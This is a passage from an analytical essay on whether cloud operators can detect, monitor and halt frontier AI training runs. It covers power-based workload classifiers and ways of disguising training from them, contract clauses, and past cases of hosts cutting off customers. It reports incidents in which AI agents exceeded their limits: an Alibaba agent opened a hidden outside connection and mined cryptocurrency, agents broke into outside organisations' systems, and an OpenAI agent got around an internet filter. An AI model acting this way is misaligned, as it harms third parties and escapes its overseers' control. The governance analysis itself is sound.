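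Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier in response. The classifier detected at least 99.6 per cent of unfamiliar disguises that spread training over several chips. It did worst against single-chip disguises designed with full knowledge of how an earlier version worked, detecting between 43 and 87 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. The result for several chips is more relevant to frontier training, but the largest machines in the study had only eight chips.

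All these figures depend on the measurements being genuine. A customer of a large general cloud normally can't alter the layer beneath its rented machines, but a customer that rents whole machines controls much more of the software that reports the measurements. It might therefore be able to send the operator false ones. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that chips would need tamper-resistant reporting to rule this out.

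An operator could also measure the electricity from outside. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) attached a current sensor to the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 other workloads, and distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. Training was most recognisable when the software updated the model's parameters.

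They also tried four ways of disguising training. When tested on each disguise after being trained on the others, the classifier detected three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time. It detected the fourth only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, though an extra rule raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent. If a frontier run normally cost $500 million, even the smallest slowdown would add nearly $200 million in computing costs.

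A sensor on every chip would be impractical for most operators, but a meter for the whole building might be enough. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for finding the once-a-second rhythm of training steps in a building's total power draw. The method has to track changes in this rhythm, because overheating chips and congested networks alter the length of the steps. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs and raised false alarms 1 per cent of the time.

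The strongest disguise tested hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small-scale experiments, a developer using this disguise needed roughly two to three and a half times as much computation to train an equally good model. A data-center company with no access to the machines might therefore be able to tell that its tenant was training a model.

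Detecting training from power readings at the meter is less well established than the results for single chips, because Kimpson and colleagues tested the method on simulated power data, not on measurements from a real data center. Their main results also assume that the electrical equipment between the chips and the meter doesn't smooth out fluctuations in power. The method detects a regular rhythm in power use, which some workloads other than training also produce.

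A month later, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a method that needs no examples of training. A verifier records the chip's electric current while it does its declared work, such as serving a model, and then looks for differences from that recording. On one H200, the method caught all 188 training episodes that Kimpson had hidden among serving, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

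The method depends on the original recording. If the recording leaves out some of the declared work, the monitor raises constant false alarms, so the person checking knows that something is wrong. Kimpson found a more serious problem. When training contaminated the recording, the monitor could miss hidden training without raising any alarm. An operator would need to be sure what the customer was running during the recording.

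These experiments suggest that a determined customer can disguise training, but doing so usually takes considerably more time or computing. No experiment has tested this on a working cluster of 100,000 chips, where the customer would have more telemetry to falsify, but more varied work would also make classification harder.

Training may also become harder to distinguish from serving. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that classifiers work only as long as the two leave different traces, and that this may change as the methods become more alike. Reinforcement learning already combines training and serving. A model attempts many tasks, and the software then adjusts its parameters to favor the more successful attempts. During the attempts, the cluster does much the same work as when serving users.

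Cloud operators that host the biggest developers usually know already that these customers train models. Oracle, for example, knows this about OpenAI without measuring its power use. Classifying workloads is more useful for checking whether an unfamiliar customer is telling the truth, or whether a developer has kept a promise to stop training.

### What stays hidden

Telemetry measures how much work the chips do but reveals little about what the model is being trained on. Two developers might rent identical clusters for 90 days, one to train a general assistant and the other to train a similar model with a large added collection of material on making pathogens more contagious. Their bills, power draw, network traffic and checkpoint sizes would be about the same.

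The operator also can't see what the model is able to do. Developers themselves discover many of its abilities only by testing, and a safety test looks much like serving users because the model is answering questions in both cases. An operator might notice that part of the cluster had switched from training to shorter jobs, but it wouldn't know what the questions were or whether the answers had alarmed anyone. It also couldn't tell whether the developer intended to release the model with strong safeguards, release it with none, or keep it for its own use.

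An operator that controls the storage or the management layer might be able to find out by reading the customer's code and data, but it has generally promised not to. Confidential computing would make that much harder. The chip keeps the code and data encrypted wherever the operator might read them and decrypts them only inside a protected area. Before the customer hands over its encryption keys, the hardware produces a signed statement of what software is running there, so the customer can check that the operator hasn't added anything. If the protection works, the operator can't read the contents even under a court order.

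The operator would still know how many chips the customer used and how much power they drew, though it might lose some of the more detailed chip measurements. Jiang and colleagues' method should also keep working, because it uses the size and timing of messages, not their contents.

Confidential computing could also let an operator learn more, if the developer agreed. The same signed statements could prove that a developer had run a particular safety test with a particular result, or had left certain data out of the training, without revealing anything else. They wouldn't show whether the test was a good one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes the aim of giving assurances about a workload without direct access to code or data. In 2024, Heim and his co-authors cautioned that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial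 use.

### Who noticed first

Real incidents show roughly what operators notice in practice. A host's equipment helped most in an incident at Alibaba, where a team was training ROME, an AI agent (a model that can take actions, such as running programs, as well as answer questions). The team reports in *Let It Flow* (2025) that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers early one morning. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach the company's internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

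The team first suspected an intruder or a badly configured network. When the violations kept recurring, the team compared the times of the firewall's alerts with its records of the training run and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent ran code. In one case the agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer, and it had also used some of the training chips to mine cryptocurrency, though nobody had asked it to do either.

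The host's firewall therefore raised the first alert, but tracing the activity to the model required the developer's logs. The paper doesn't mention anyone at Alibaba Cloud investigating the cause. The firewall was a security service protecting the team's servers, and the developer and the host belonged to the same corporate group. An operator outside the group might have sent the same alert and heard nothing more. The paper gives few details that an outsider could check, such as dates or the logs.

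A purchase by Shenzhen University shows what an operator can miss about its own customers. The university spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips in Amazon's cloud for an unspecified project, according to a Reuters report carried by Taipei Times (2024). It bought the access through an intermediary, Yunda Technology. At least 11 Chinese organisations had sought restricted American technology or cloud services, many of them through intermediaries, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

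Amazon replied that it complied with all applicable laws. That was probably correct, since the ban on selling these chips to China did not cover renting them out. Amazon may have known who the final user was and seen no reason to object, or it may have known only the intermediary. Journalists made the arrangement public, as they did with the Israeli military customer that Microsoft later reviewed.

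The amount of computing was tiny. At $3 per chip-hour, $28,000 would pay for about 9,300 hours, enough to run 13 chips for a month. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, the total would be roughly 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than one seven-thousandth of 10^26. A rule that applied only to large runs would not have caught it. To find it, an operator would have had to ask its resellers who their customers were.

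In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026 and Fortune's coverage, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents were probably responsible.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The tests dated back to April. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI reported this itself and stopped the run, according to Press Trust of India.

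There appears to be no public evidence that a cloud operator noticed any of these incidents first or helped trace them. Hosts may have noticed something but been prevented by their contracts from talking about their customers. But the incidents suggest why a host might overlook such behavior. A test of hacking skills is supposed to produce traffic that looks like hacking, and an agent in training may have permission to use some outside services but not others. To recognize a breach, an operator would need to know what limits the developer had set.

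### Which dangers an operator could discover alone

An operator is most likely to discover dangers that involve the customer's identity or the amount of computing it uses. It can find out that a customer is under sanctions, unless an intermediary conceals this, and it can notice that a customer is using a very large cluster without having declared a training run. It also knows when a run is much larger than any it has hosted before. Heim and his co-authors expect new abilities, and the risks that come with them, to appear first in models that need a great deal of computing, so exceptional size is at least a reason to ask questions.

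An operator may also notice harmful activity that crosses its network, such as attacks on other companies, attempts to enter the operator's internal systems, or the transfer of a whole checkpoint to an unfamiliar address, which could mean that someone is stealing the model. It would then have specific evidence and could warn the developer within minutes, but it usually couldn't tell whether an intruder, an employee or the model was responsible.

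The operator depends on the developer to tell it about most of the dangers that make frontier training controversial. It can't discover by itself that a model has learned to help with biological weapons, that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, or that the developer has ignored a bad result. If the model is damaging the developer's files or sabotaging the developer's research without leaving the cluster, the operator's measurements may look normal.

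Even the developer may miss some of these dangers. The operator can learn about the ones the developer does know of without a formal report. An outside evaluator could pass on a conclusion, or a worried employee could call the operator. In the emergency imagined earlier, in which a model escapes its developer's controls, the operator knows about the danger only because the developer's engineers have told it.

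## What an operator can do to stop a training run

An operator that believes a warning from a developer's engineers usually has several technical ways to stop the run, but it may have promised the developer not to use them.

### From refusing new machines to cutting the power

The mildest measure is to refuse the developer any more capacity. The current run continues, at least at first, but large clusters need constant repair. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, about one every three hours, most of them caused by hardware problems. An operator that stopped replacing broken machines would degrade a run over weeks, which is too slow for an emergency.

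The operator can also revoke the customer's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that the customer's staff and software use to manage the rented machines. The staff then can't start new machines and often can't reach their stored data. But programs already running may continue until they need a new key, so revoking credentials alone could lock out the engineers while the training run continues.

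An operator can cut the network in two places. If it cuts the cluster's outside connection, training can continue on data stored nearby, but the model can't reach computers outside the cluster and nobody can copy a checkpoint out. That would have been a proportionate response to ROME, the Alibaba agent that opened a hidden connection to an outside machine. If the operator cuts the fast internal network between the chips, training stops almost immediately, because the chips exchange results in every training step.

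An operator that provides the storage can also block access to it. The run stalls the next time it has to load data or save a checkpoint, and the developer can't retrieve earlier checkpoints. An operator that only wants to end the run would more likely take back the machines through the management layer, as it might with a customer who hasn't paid.

Switching off the power is the strongest measure, and no software on the cluster can prevent it. But it may also cut off other customers in the same building, and the sudden drop in demand can strain the electricity grid. In July 2024, a power-line fault in Virginia caused about 60 data centers to switch to backup power at once. This removed roughly 1,500 megawatts of demand, and grid staff had to lower the voltage. Astra's cluster probably drew about a fifth as much power. An operator with a choice would stop the job before powering down the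 machines.

The developer usually keeps more of these controls when it rents whole machines, and most of them when it leases its own chips.

| Measure | Effect on a run in progress | Who controls it when the developer rents whole machines | Who controls it when the developer leases its own chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing new capacity | None at first | Operator | Chip lessor and data-center company |
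| Revoking credentials | Locks out staff, but programs may continue | Operator for the management layer, developer inside the machines | Developer |
| Cutting the outside connection | Training continues in isolation | Operator | Developer, or the data-center company if it supplies the line |
| Cutting the internal network | Stops almost immediately | Operator | Developer |
| Withholding storage | Stops at the next save or read | Operator, if it provides the storage | Developer |
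| Taking back the machines | Stops immediately | Operator | Developer |
| Switching off the power | Stops immediately | Operator or its landlord | Data-center company |

Under an arrangement such as Anthropic Direct, an outsider may have no effective tool except the power switch.

### What a stop achieves

A stopped run loses only the work done since its last checkpoint. Developers choose how often to save by balancing the time that saving takes against the work they would lose in a crash. The computer scientist John Young published a widely used approximation in 1974:

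best interval ≈ √(2 × time to save × average time between faults)

If 100,000 chips failed at the same rate as Meta's, a fault would interrupt the run about every 30 minutes. If saving took one minute, the best interval between saves would be √(2 × 1 × 30), or about eight minutes. Even a developer that saved only once an hour would lose at most an hour's work each time the run stopped, worth $250,000 to $350,000 at the prices Infobae assumed for Astra's cluster.

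This assumes that the developer keeps a copy somewhere the operator doesn't control, which is easy to arrange. A checkpoint for a model with a trillion parameters is about 14 terabytes and takes about 19 minutes to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection. The developer could send one to another company's storage every hour.

Most of the harm to the developer then comes from the delay before training can resume. The developer has to find a suitable cluster, move its training data there, adapt its software and test that everything works. If this takes three months, the delay does far more harm than the lost hour of training.

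The operator has much more leverage if the only checkpoints are on its storage. If it blocked access on day 60 of a 90-day run, the developer would have to repeat two months of training, at a cost of roughly $360 million to $504 million on the same assumptions. The operator could then demand almost anything, so a sensible developer will keep copies of the checkpoints elsewhere.

Blocking access to checkpoints is harder to justify than stopping the machines, because the checkpoints belong to the customer. An operator worried about danger could stop the run, keep the checkpoints intact and leave a court or regulator to decide who may have them.

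Stopping a run prevents further training on the operator's own cluster, but the partly trained model still exists. A model two thirds of the way through training may already have the abilities that alarmed the engineers, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training it did. If the developer or a thief has a copy elsewhere, they could use it.

### What operators have promised

The large clouds' standard terms give them broad rights to suspend or terminate service. Amazon's customer agreement lets it suspend a customer immediately on notice for breaking the agreement, or if the customer's use creates a security risk or could expose Amazon or others to liability. Amazon can also end the agreement without giving a reason on 30 days' notice. Google normally gives a customer 24 hours to correct a breach of its acceptable-use policy, but can suspend faster in emergencies. Microsoft promises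 to suspend only as much of the service as it needs to, and can terminate if the customer hasn't fixed the problem within 60 days.

None of these terms was written with frontier training in mind, and training a dangerous model might not break any of them. The terms also may not apply to the largest developers, which negotiate their own contracts.

One such contract is CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which CoreWeave has published with parts blacked out. The two chief executives signed it in May 2025, and it covers the rental of whole physical machines. It is relevant to training because CoreWeave (2025) announced in September 2025 that an expanded deal would power the training of OpenAI's most advanced models.

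The agreement bars CoreWeave from suspending service except in a few listed cases. It may suspend service to obey a court or law-enforcement order that expressly requires suspension, or a binding demand from a regulator with authority over it. The other cases are outages that both companies have agreed on, events beyond CoreWeave's control such as natural disasters, and OpenAI's failure to pay an undisputed bill. Danger to the public is not on the list. When CoreWeave obeys an order, it must notify OpenAI at once if the law allows, help OpenAI challenge a court or law-enforcement order if OpenAI wants to, and restore service as soon as it reasonably can.

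CoreWeave can't get around this by terminating the contract. If OpenAI uses the machines unlawfully or breaks the acceptable-use policy, CoreWeave has only an indemnity, under which OpenAI covers CoreWeave's losses if someone else sues it. The agreement expressly bars CoreWeave from terminating for such use. For other serious breaches, CoreWeave must give OpenAI notice and time to fix them. If it then terminates, it must normally keep the service running for a further period so that OpenAI can move. The lengths of these periods are among the parts CoreWeave blacked out.

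The contract also limits what CoreWeave can learn and whom it can tell. CoreWeave may collect statistics only about its own performance, such as uptime, capacity use and security events, which would make it hard to build the workload classifiers that Heim and his co-authors proposed. It has no right to examine OpenAI's data for legal problems. It can't pass on OpenAI's confidential information unless OpenAI consents or the law requires it. A CoreWeave manager who took the engineers' call and then warned the government might therefore put the company in breach. A court might well refuse to punish a warning about a threat to life, but the manager couldn't be certain of that at the time.

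If CoreWeave stopped a run without a contractual right to do so, OpenAI could claim damages, probably including the extra cost of renting a replacement cluster. The agreement excludes lost revenue and caps most claims at an amount that CoreWeave blacked out, but neither limit applies to wilful misconduct. Deliberately switching off a customer might not count as wilful misconduct under New York law, which governs the contract. In *Metropolitan Life v. Noble Lowndes* (1994), the state's highest court held that a similar exception for "willful acts" covered only conduct intended to harm the other party, so a company that deliberately broke its contract for its own economic benefit could still rely on its liability cap. An operator that stopped a run to protect the public would have at least as good an argument for relying on its cap, though the wording of the two contracts differs.

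CoreWeave kept much more freedom in its contract with Meta. The *Master Services Agreement* lets CoreWeave temporarily limit or suspend service, at its "sole discretion" and without liability, for emergency maintenance or to protect its network and systems. Breaking the acceptable-use policy counts as a breach, and if Meta commits a material breach and doesn't fix it in time, CoreWeave can terminate the contract and still collect the remaining fees, which removes much of the financial reason not to act. But CoreWeave's discretion to suspend service covers threats to computer systems, so it could isolate a model that was attacking its network, but probably not one that was learning to design pathogens.

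The same company therefore has quite different powers over two customers with similar machines. This weakens the claim that operators in general can stop the runs they host. It also gives some support to the view that operators should act only under public rules, because a court order would override even the OpenAI contract. To pause an OpenAI run briefly in an emergency on its own initiative, the operator would need a new law or a new contract clause. The clause shouldn't be hard to draft, since the agreement already provides for suspension at OpenAI's request. The two companies could extend that to requests from a named safety officer or an outside evaluator.

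### SpaceX and Anthropic

Elon Musk has claimed a much broader power to stop service than any in CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI. In February 2026 he called the behavior of Anthropic's model Claude "misanthropic and evil", according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. In May SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Musk wrote on X that he had spent much of the previous week with senior Anthropic staff and was impressed by their efforts to make Claude good for humanity. He added that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity".

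Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, noted that the companies' announcement had not mentioned such a right and that it was unclear whether the contract did. Outsiders still can't check the contract. According to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX in May whether it had considered filing the agreements, and SpaceX replied that the rules didn't require it to. The passages that Cape Fear Advisors quote from both companies' filings describe an ordinary right to cancel on notice and don't mention harm to humanity.

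Musk may have been describing a real clause, a spoken understanding or his own intentions. If there is a clause, much depends on who decides what counts as harm. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk would, and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. A judge also might not apply Musk's words to a dangerous model that was still in training, because an AI "engages in actions" mainly once people are using it.

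The right to cancel, or at least the public description of it, has changed several times. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that SpaceX's prospectus said in May that either company could end the deal on 90 days' notice. Eight days later, Musk described it as a 180-day lease, with 90 days' notice after that. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term and "might need it back at some point" if computing became very scarce, according to The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six-month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*. That is a commercial reason for taking back a cluster, unrelated to safety.

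The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* pointed out that the prospectus hadn't mentioned a six-month term. According to the final version, dated 12 June, either company could give 90 days' notice after an initial three months. That adds up to about six months, so Musk may have been including the notice period in his figure.

By October the companies had amended the agreements. According to Anthropic's prospectus, neither side can cancel during initial periods that end in January and March 2027. After that, either can leave on 90 days' notice. IBTimes UK reported the same terms on 20 November. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that the two agreements could end in early April and at the end of May 2027 at the earliest. So in December 2026 SpaceX can't yet give notice, unless it has the separate contractual right that Musk claimed.

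A 90-day notice period would be a poor way to stop a training run. A developer that received notice on the day training began could finish most or all of a run as long as Astra's before it had to leave. The clause mainly lets SpaceX end a commercial relationship, and SpaceX seems to include such clauses in its contracts routinely. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* describes a contract with Google that either side can end on 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026.

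Musk later sounded less threatening. When an X user suggested in July that he could cripple Anthropic by cutting off its computing, he replied that he would "never cut them off in a way that hurt them badly", according to the Miami Herald. eWeek's *Elon Musk Says He Was Wrong About Anthropic, Calls It AI Leader* took this as a refusal to use the contract against a competitor, but the reply does not bind SpaceX. The investor Gene Munster, whom Roytburg interviewed, gave the deal an 80 per cent chance of still existing in two years. He was less worried about the wording of the provision than about Musk's history of changing his mind.

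Ending the deal would also be expensive for SpaceX. One customer supplied 34.5 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter, about $5 billion, and Bloomberg reported that this customer was Anthropic. However, SpaceX told the SEC that it could easily find other uses for the machines.

Taking back the cluster might not interrupt any training run. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* says the capacity would go mainly to serving Claude's subscribers. Axios reported that when Anthropic rented the cluster, its revenue and usage were growing at an annual rate of 80 times, when it had planned for 10. Anthropic also raised its customers' usage limits when it announced the deal. Anthropic could still use some of its capacity at Colossus 1 or Colossus 2 for training.

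If SpaceX cut off a cluster that served users, the public would notice within minutes, while training at Amazon's New Carlisle site would continue. Anthropic might then move some of Amazon's chips from training to serving users, so SpaceX could slow a run it didn't host. But Anthropic would decide how much to slow the run, and might prefer to limit customers' usage instead.

### Parler and Unit 8200

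Amazon and Microsoft have each cut off a customer over harm to other people. Neither customer was training a frontier model, but the cases show how fast a host can act, what evidence it uses and what the customer does next.

Parler was a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. On the evening of 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told the company that it would suspend Parler's account just before midnight the next day. Amazon said it had reported 98 posts to Parler over several weeks that clearly encouraged violence, and that Parler had no effective way of removing such material. Apple and Google had already taken action against Parler's app.

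Parler sued on 11 January, claiming among other things that its contract entitled it to 30 days to correct a breach. Ten days later Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order Amazon to restore the service. She noted that the contract also allowed Amazon to suspend or terminate immediately for a breach, and that Parler hadn't denied breaking the rules on content. A developer seeking a court order to turn its cluster back on would probably have a better case if its contract resembled OpenAI's with CoreWeave.

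Amazon promised to preserve Parler's data and help it move. Several other companies also refused to work with Parler, and it was offline for about five weeks before it returned on 15 February with a small host called SkySilk, although it needed only ordinary servers. The data survived, and nearly all the harm to Parler came from the delay.

Amazon's evidence was public posts. Microsoft had a harder task with Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft had announced in May that a review had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. After the report, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to help it investigate again.

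Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced on 25 September, about seven weeks after the journalists published, that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. Smith wrote that the investigators had examined Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, without reading the customer's content. The records supported parts of the reporting, such as that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services.

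This is encouraging for anyone who wants operators to investigate without breaking their privacy promises, but the investigators knew what to look for because journalists with inside sources had told them. Billing records can confirm that a customer has stored a great deal of data in the Netherlands, but not that the data consists of phone calls. An operator checking a whistleblower's account of a training run would face the same limit.

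Microsoft acted too late to keep the data on its machines. The Guardian reported that the archive held up to 8,000 terabytes and that the unit seemed to have moved it out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon. If that is right, the unit moved the equivalent of more than 500 large checkpoints while Microsoft was still reviewing its records. Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance, which matters to some degree on most accounts of complicity, but it may have done little to prevent the surveillance itself.

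Microsoft was free to act under its contract, but Google and Amazon reportedly gave up much of that freedom in Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract they won from the Israeli government in 2021. In October 2025 the same three outlets reported, citing leaked finance ministry documents, that the companies are not allowed to suspend or restrict the government's access, even if the government breaks their usual terms of service. They could face financial penalties and legal action if they cut off or limit access. Israeli officials reportedly wanted this protection in case employees, shareholders or foreign courts put pressure on the companies. Google and Amazon denied that they would evade their legal obligations. The full contract isn't public.

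OpenAI obtained something similar from CoreWeave, with an exception for lawful orders. Both customers had good reason to want it, since no government or developer wants its essential systems to depend on a supplier's opinion of its conduct. An operator that signs such a contract to win the business can't easily argue later that the contract prevented it from acting, though the argument is stronger if every competitor was offering the same terms.

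### Pauses that developers ordered themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026, and in each case the developer made the decision. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for release. It delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and, for several weeks, paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks.

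OpenAI stopped the run in which an agent got around an internet filter on 20 September. By 25 September it had also announced a pause of all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, such as web browsers or programs. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to the 20 September incident, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier ones in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

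Anthropic could switch off its risky environments and leave the rest of its training running because it knew which environments were risky. Amazon, as its host, could have taken back machines but would have had to guess which ones. The developers also kept their checkpoints and clusters, breached no contract by stopping their own training, and could restart when they chose.

A voluntary pause is weak because the company that decides when to resume is losing money while it waits, and outsiders mostly have to take its word that it has stopped. A cloud operator could help without judging the model. The developer could ask the operator to suspend part of a cluster and restore it only after an outside evaluator agreed. The operator would be acting on the developer's instructions, which even CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI seems to permit, and a manager who wanted to restart early would have to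 persuade someone outside the company.

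## How easily a developer can replace its operator

A developer that dislikes its host's conditions can look for another host. How easy this is depends partly on timing, although the operators' defenders assume that it is easy and that a developer could replace its operator more readily than any other supplier. A developer that hasn't yet signed a contract can compare offers while its existing machines keep working. A developer in the middle of a run loses training time while it searches, unless the operator gives notice and keeps the cluster running in the meantime.

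### Before a contract

Anthropic has tried to avoid depending on one host. It says it trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Nvidia's GPUs. Its prospectus also lists AMD's chips, though the first capacity under its AMD supply agreement isn't due until 2027. Forlini reports that Anthropic also spent years building what it calls an orchestration layer, software that distributes work among the chips and clouds. OpenAI has contracts with at least six operators, counting TensorWave. Its training fleet ran on Nvidia chips in March. Most operators rent those out, so OpenAI could change hosts without rewriting much software.

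For OpenAI, then, an operator is easier to replace than Nvidia. The comparison is less clear for Anthropic, because some of its hosts also design chips. Anthropic gets Trainium chips from Amazon, so leaving Amazon would mean changing both host and chip. But it could stop using Nvidia's chips and continue training on the other kinds. TSMC fabricates all four kinds, so it is much harder to replace than any operator.

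Having several possible hosts helps a developer less if none of them has a cluster available. Anthropic told investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute", according to Tom's Hardware. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026), citing reports on a leaked version of the prospectus, says Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which increasingly saw it as a competitor. Anthropic had some reason to stress unmet demand, since it was selling shares. But it also agreed to pay billions of dollars a month to a company whose chief executive had called its model evil, which suggests that it had few alternatives.

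Few companies can host the largest runs. Amazon, Oracle, Microsoft and SpaceX owned all the rented data centers listed earlier that had more computing power than 200,000 H100 chips. A new host can enter the market, as SpaceX did in May, but only if it has a suitable cluster. xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days, according to Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO*. That was exceptionally fast. Anthropic buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and warns that permits, power connections and shortages of chips or equipment could delay new data centers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.

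A developer planning a run for 2028 can choose among many hosts, but one that needs 100,000 chips next month may find only one or two, if any. This gives operators more bargaining power than "competitive market" implies. During a shortage, an operator with a free cluster can ask for outside safety tests without much fear of losing the customer.

### During a run

Moving a training run's files to another operator is cheap. In about 2023, SemiAnalysis' *Amazon Anthropic* argued that cloud lock-in was low in AI because storing and transferring data cost a trivial amount compared with computing. At an assumed five cents per gigabyte, transferring a 14-terabyte checkpoint out of the cloud would cost $700. Interrupting a run doesn't have to damage it. Albergotti's *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (2025) reported that Anthropic trained on some of Amazon's chips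 in the evenings and paused the runs during the day, when more people were using its models.

Changing to another kind of chip is harder. Engineers have to rewrite the small programs that carry out each calculation, divide the model differently to suit the new chips' memory and network, and find out why the cluster runs more slowly than it should. Different chips also round numbers slightly differently, so engineers must check that the half-trained model keeps improving as it did before. Anthropic has already done much of this work for three kinds of chip. It can train on both Trainium and TPUs, but it may not be able to move a half-finished run quickly from one to the other.

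Suppose an operator takes back a cluster without notice on day 45 of a 90-day run, and the developer has a recent checkpoint elsewhere. The delay has three parts:

delay = time to get a cluster + time to test it + remaining time × (old speed ÷ new speed − 1)

The last part is zero if the new cluster is as fast as the old one. If it is half as fast, the remaining 45 days of work take 90 days, which adds about six weeks.

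Two SpaceX deals suggest how long delivery takes. SpaceX signed its agreements with Anthropic on 3 May 2026 and phased in the first capacity during May and June, within about eight weeks. It signed with Google on 5 June for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, to be phased in by the end of September, about 17 weeks later, according to Cape Fear Advisors. For a cluster not yet built, the table uses 12 to 18 months, which is how far ahead Anthropic buys capacity.

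The other inputs are guesses: up to a week to clear other work off a cluster, two to four weeks to negotiate a contract, one to two weeks for testing, and 12 to 26 weeks to adapt the software to unfamiliar chips, starting when the developer signs the contract.

| Replacement | Time to get it, including new software | Testing | Extra time on a slower cluster | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar cluster that the developer already rents for other work | 0–1 week | 1–2 weeks | None | 1–3 weeks |
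| Cluster that it already rents, half as fast | 0–1 week | 1–2 weeks | 6 weeks | 7–9 weeks |
| Another operator's cluster, same chips | 10–21 weeks | 1–2 weeks | None | 11–23 weeks |
| Another operator's cluster, unfamiliar chips | 14–30 weeks | 1–2 weeks | None | 15–32 weeks |
| Cluster that nobody has built yet | 52–78 weeks | 1–2 weeks | None | 53–80 weeks |

The first two rows probably describe Anthropic best. Most of its computing goes to training, research and internal use, so it could clear smaller experiments off another large cluster. A developer with a single host would have to start at the third row, which includes the three-month delay assumed in earlier examples. In a severe shortage, that developer might wait more than a year.

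A large developer that loses a host may therefore be able to resume its most important run within weeks by taking computing capacity from work it values less, such as minor research projects or free access for users. An operator that cuts off a customer to stop a dangerous run could do the customer great commercial damage while barely delaying the run.

### After notice

With 90 days' notice, the developer can finish its current run, so the delay affects the next run, and the notice shortens that delay by about 13 weeks. Moving to another operator with the same chips would then delay the next run by at most ten weeks, and possibly not at all, but waiting for a new data center would delay it by 40 to 67 weeks.

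Even 90 days may be far too short for a developer to replace an operator across its whole business. SpaceX could end its agreements with Anthropic in April and May 2027 if it gives notice as soon as it can. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares that timetable with the capacity Anthropic has ordered elsewhere. Arrangements worth $213.8 billion either depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or allow for termination. Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027. Its firmer long-term commitments should come to about $45.8 billion in the year to that date, while SpaceX's capacity will cost about $37 billion a year at the full monthly rate. That comparison probably overstates SpaceX's share of the actual computing, because short-term capacity usually costs more per unit.

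Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer, made the same point in November. Asked what would happen if Anthropic could have its own data centers running overnight, he said it would be "challenged to find the magic wand", according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX CFO Sees No ‘Magic Wand’ For Anthropic’s Data Center Plans*. He added that Anthropic's growth plans for 2027 required much more computing than it already rented. Johnsen has an interest in making SpaceX look indispensable, but the delivery dates support his claim.

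So the defenders' premise is roughly right for a single run at a developer with several hosts. It is much weaker for a developer with one host, and wrong for any developer that has to replace a very large share of its computing within a few months.

### Replacing the customer

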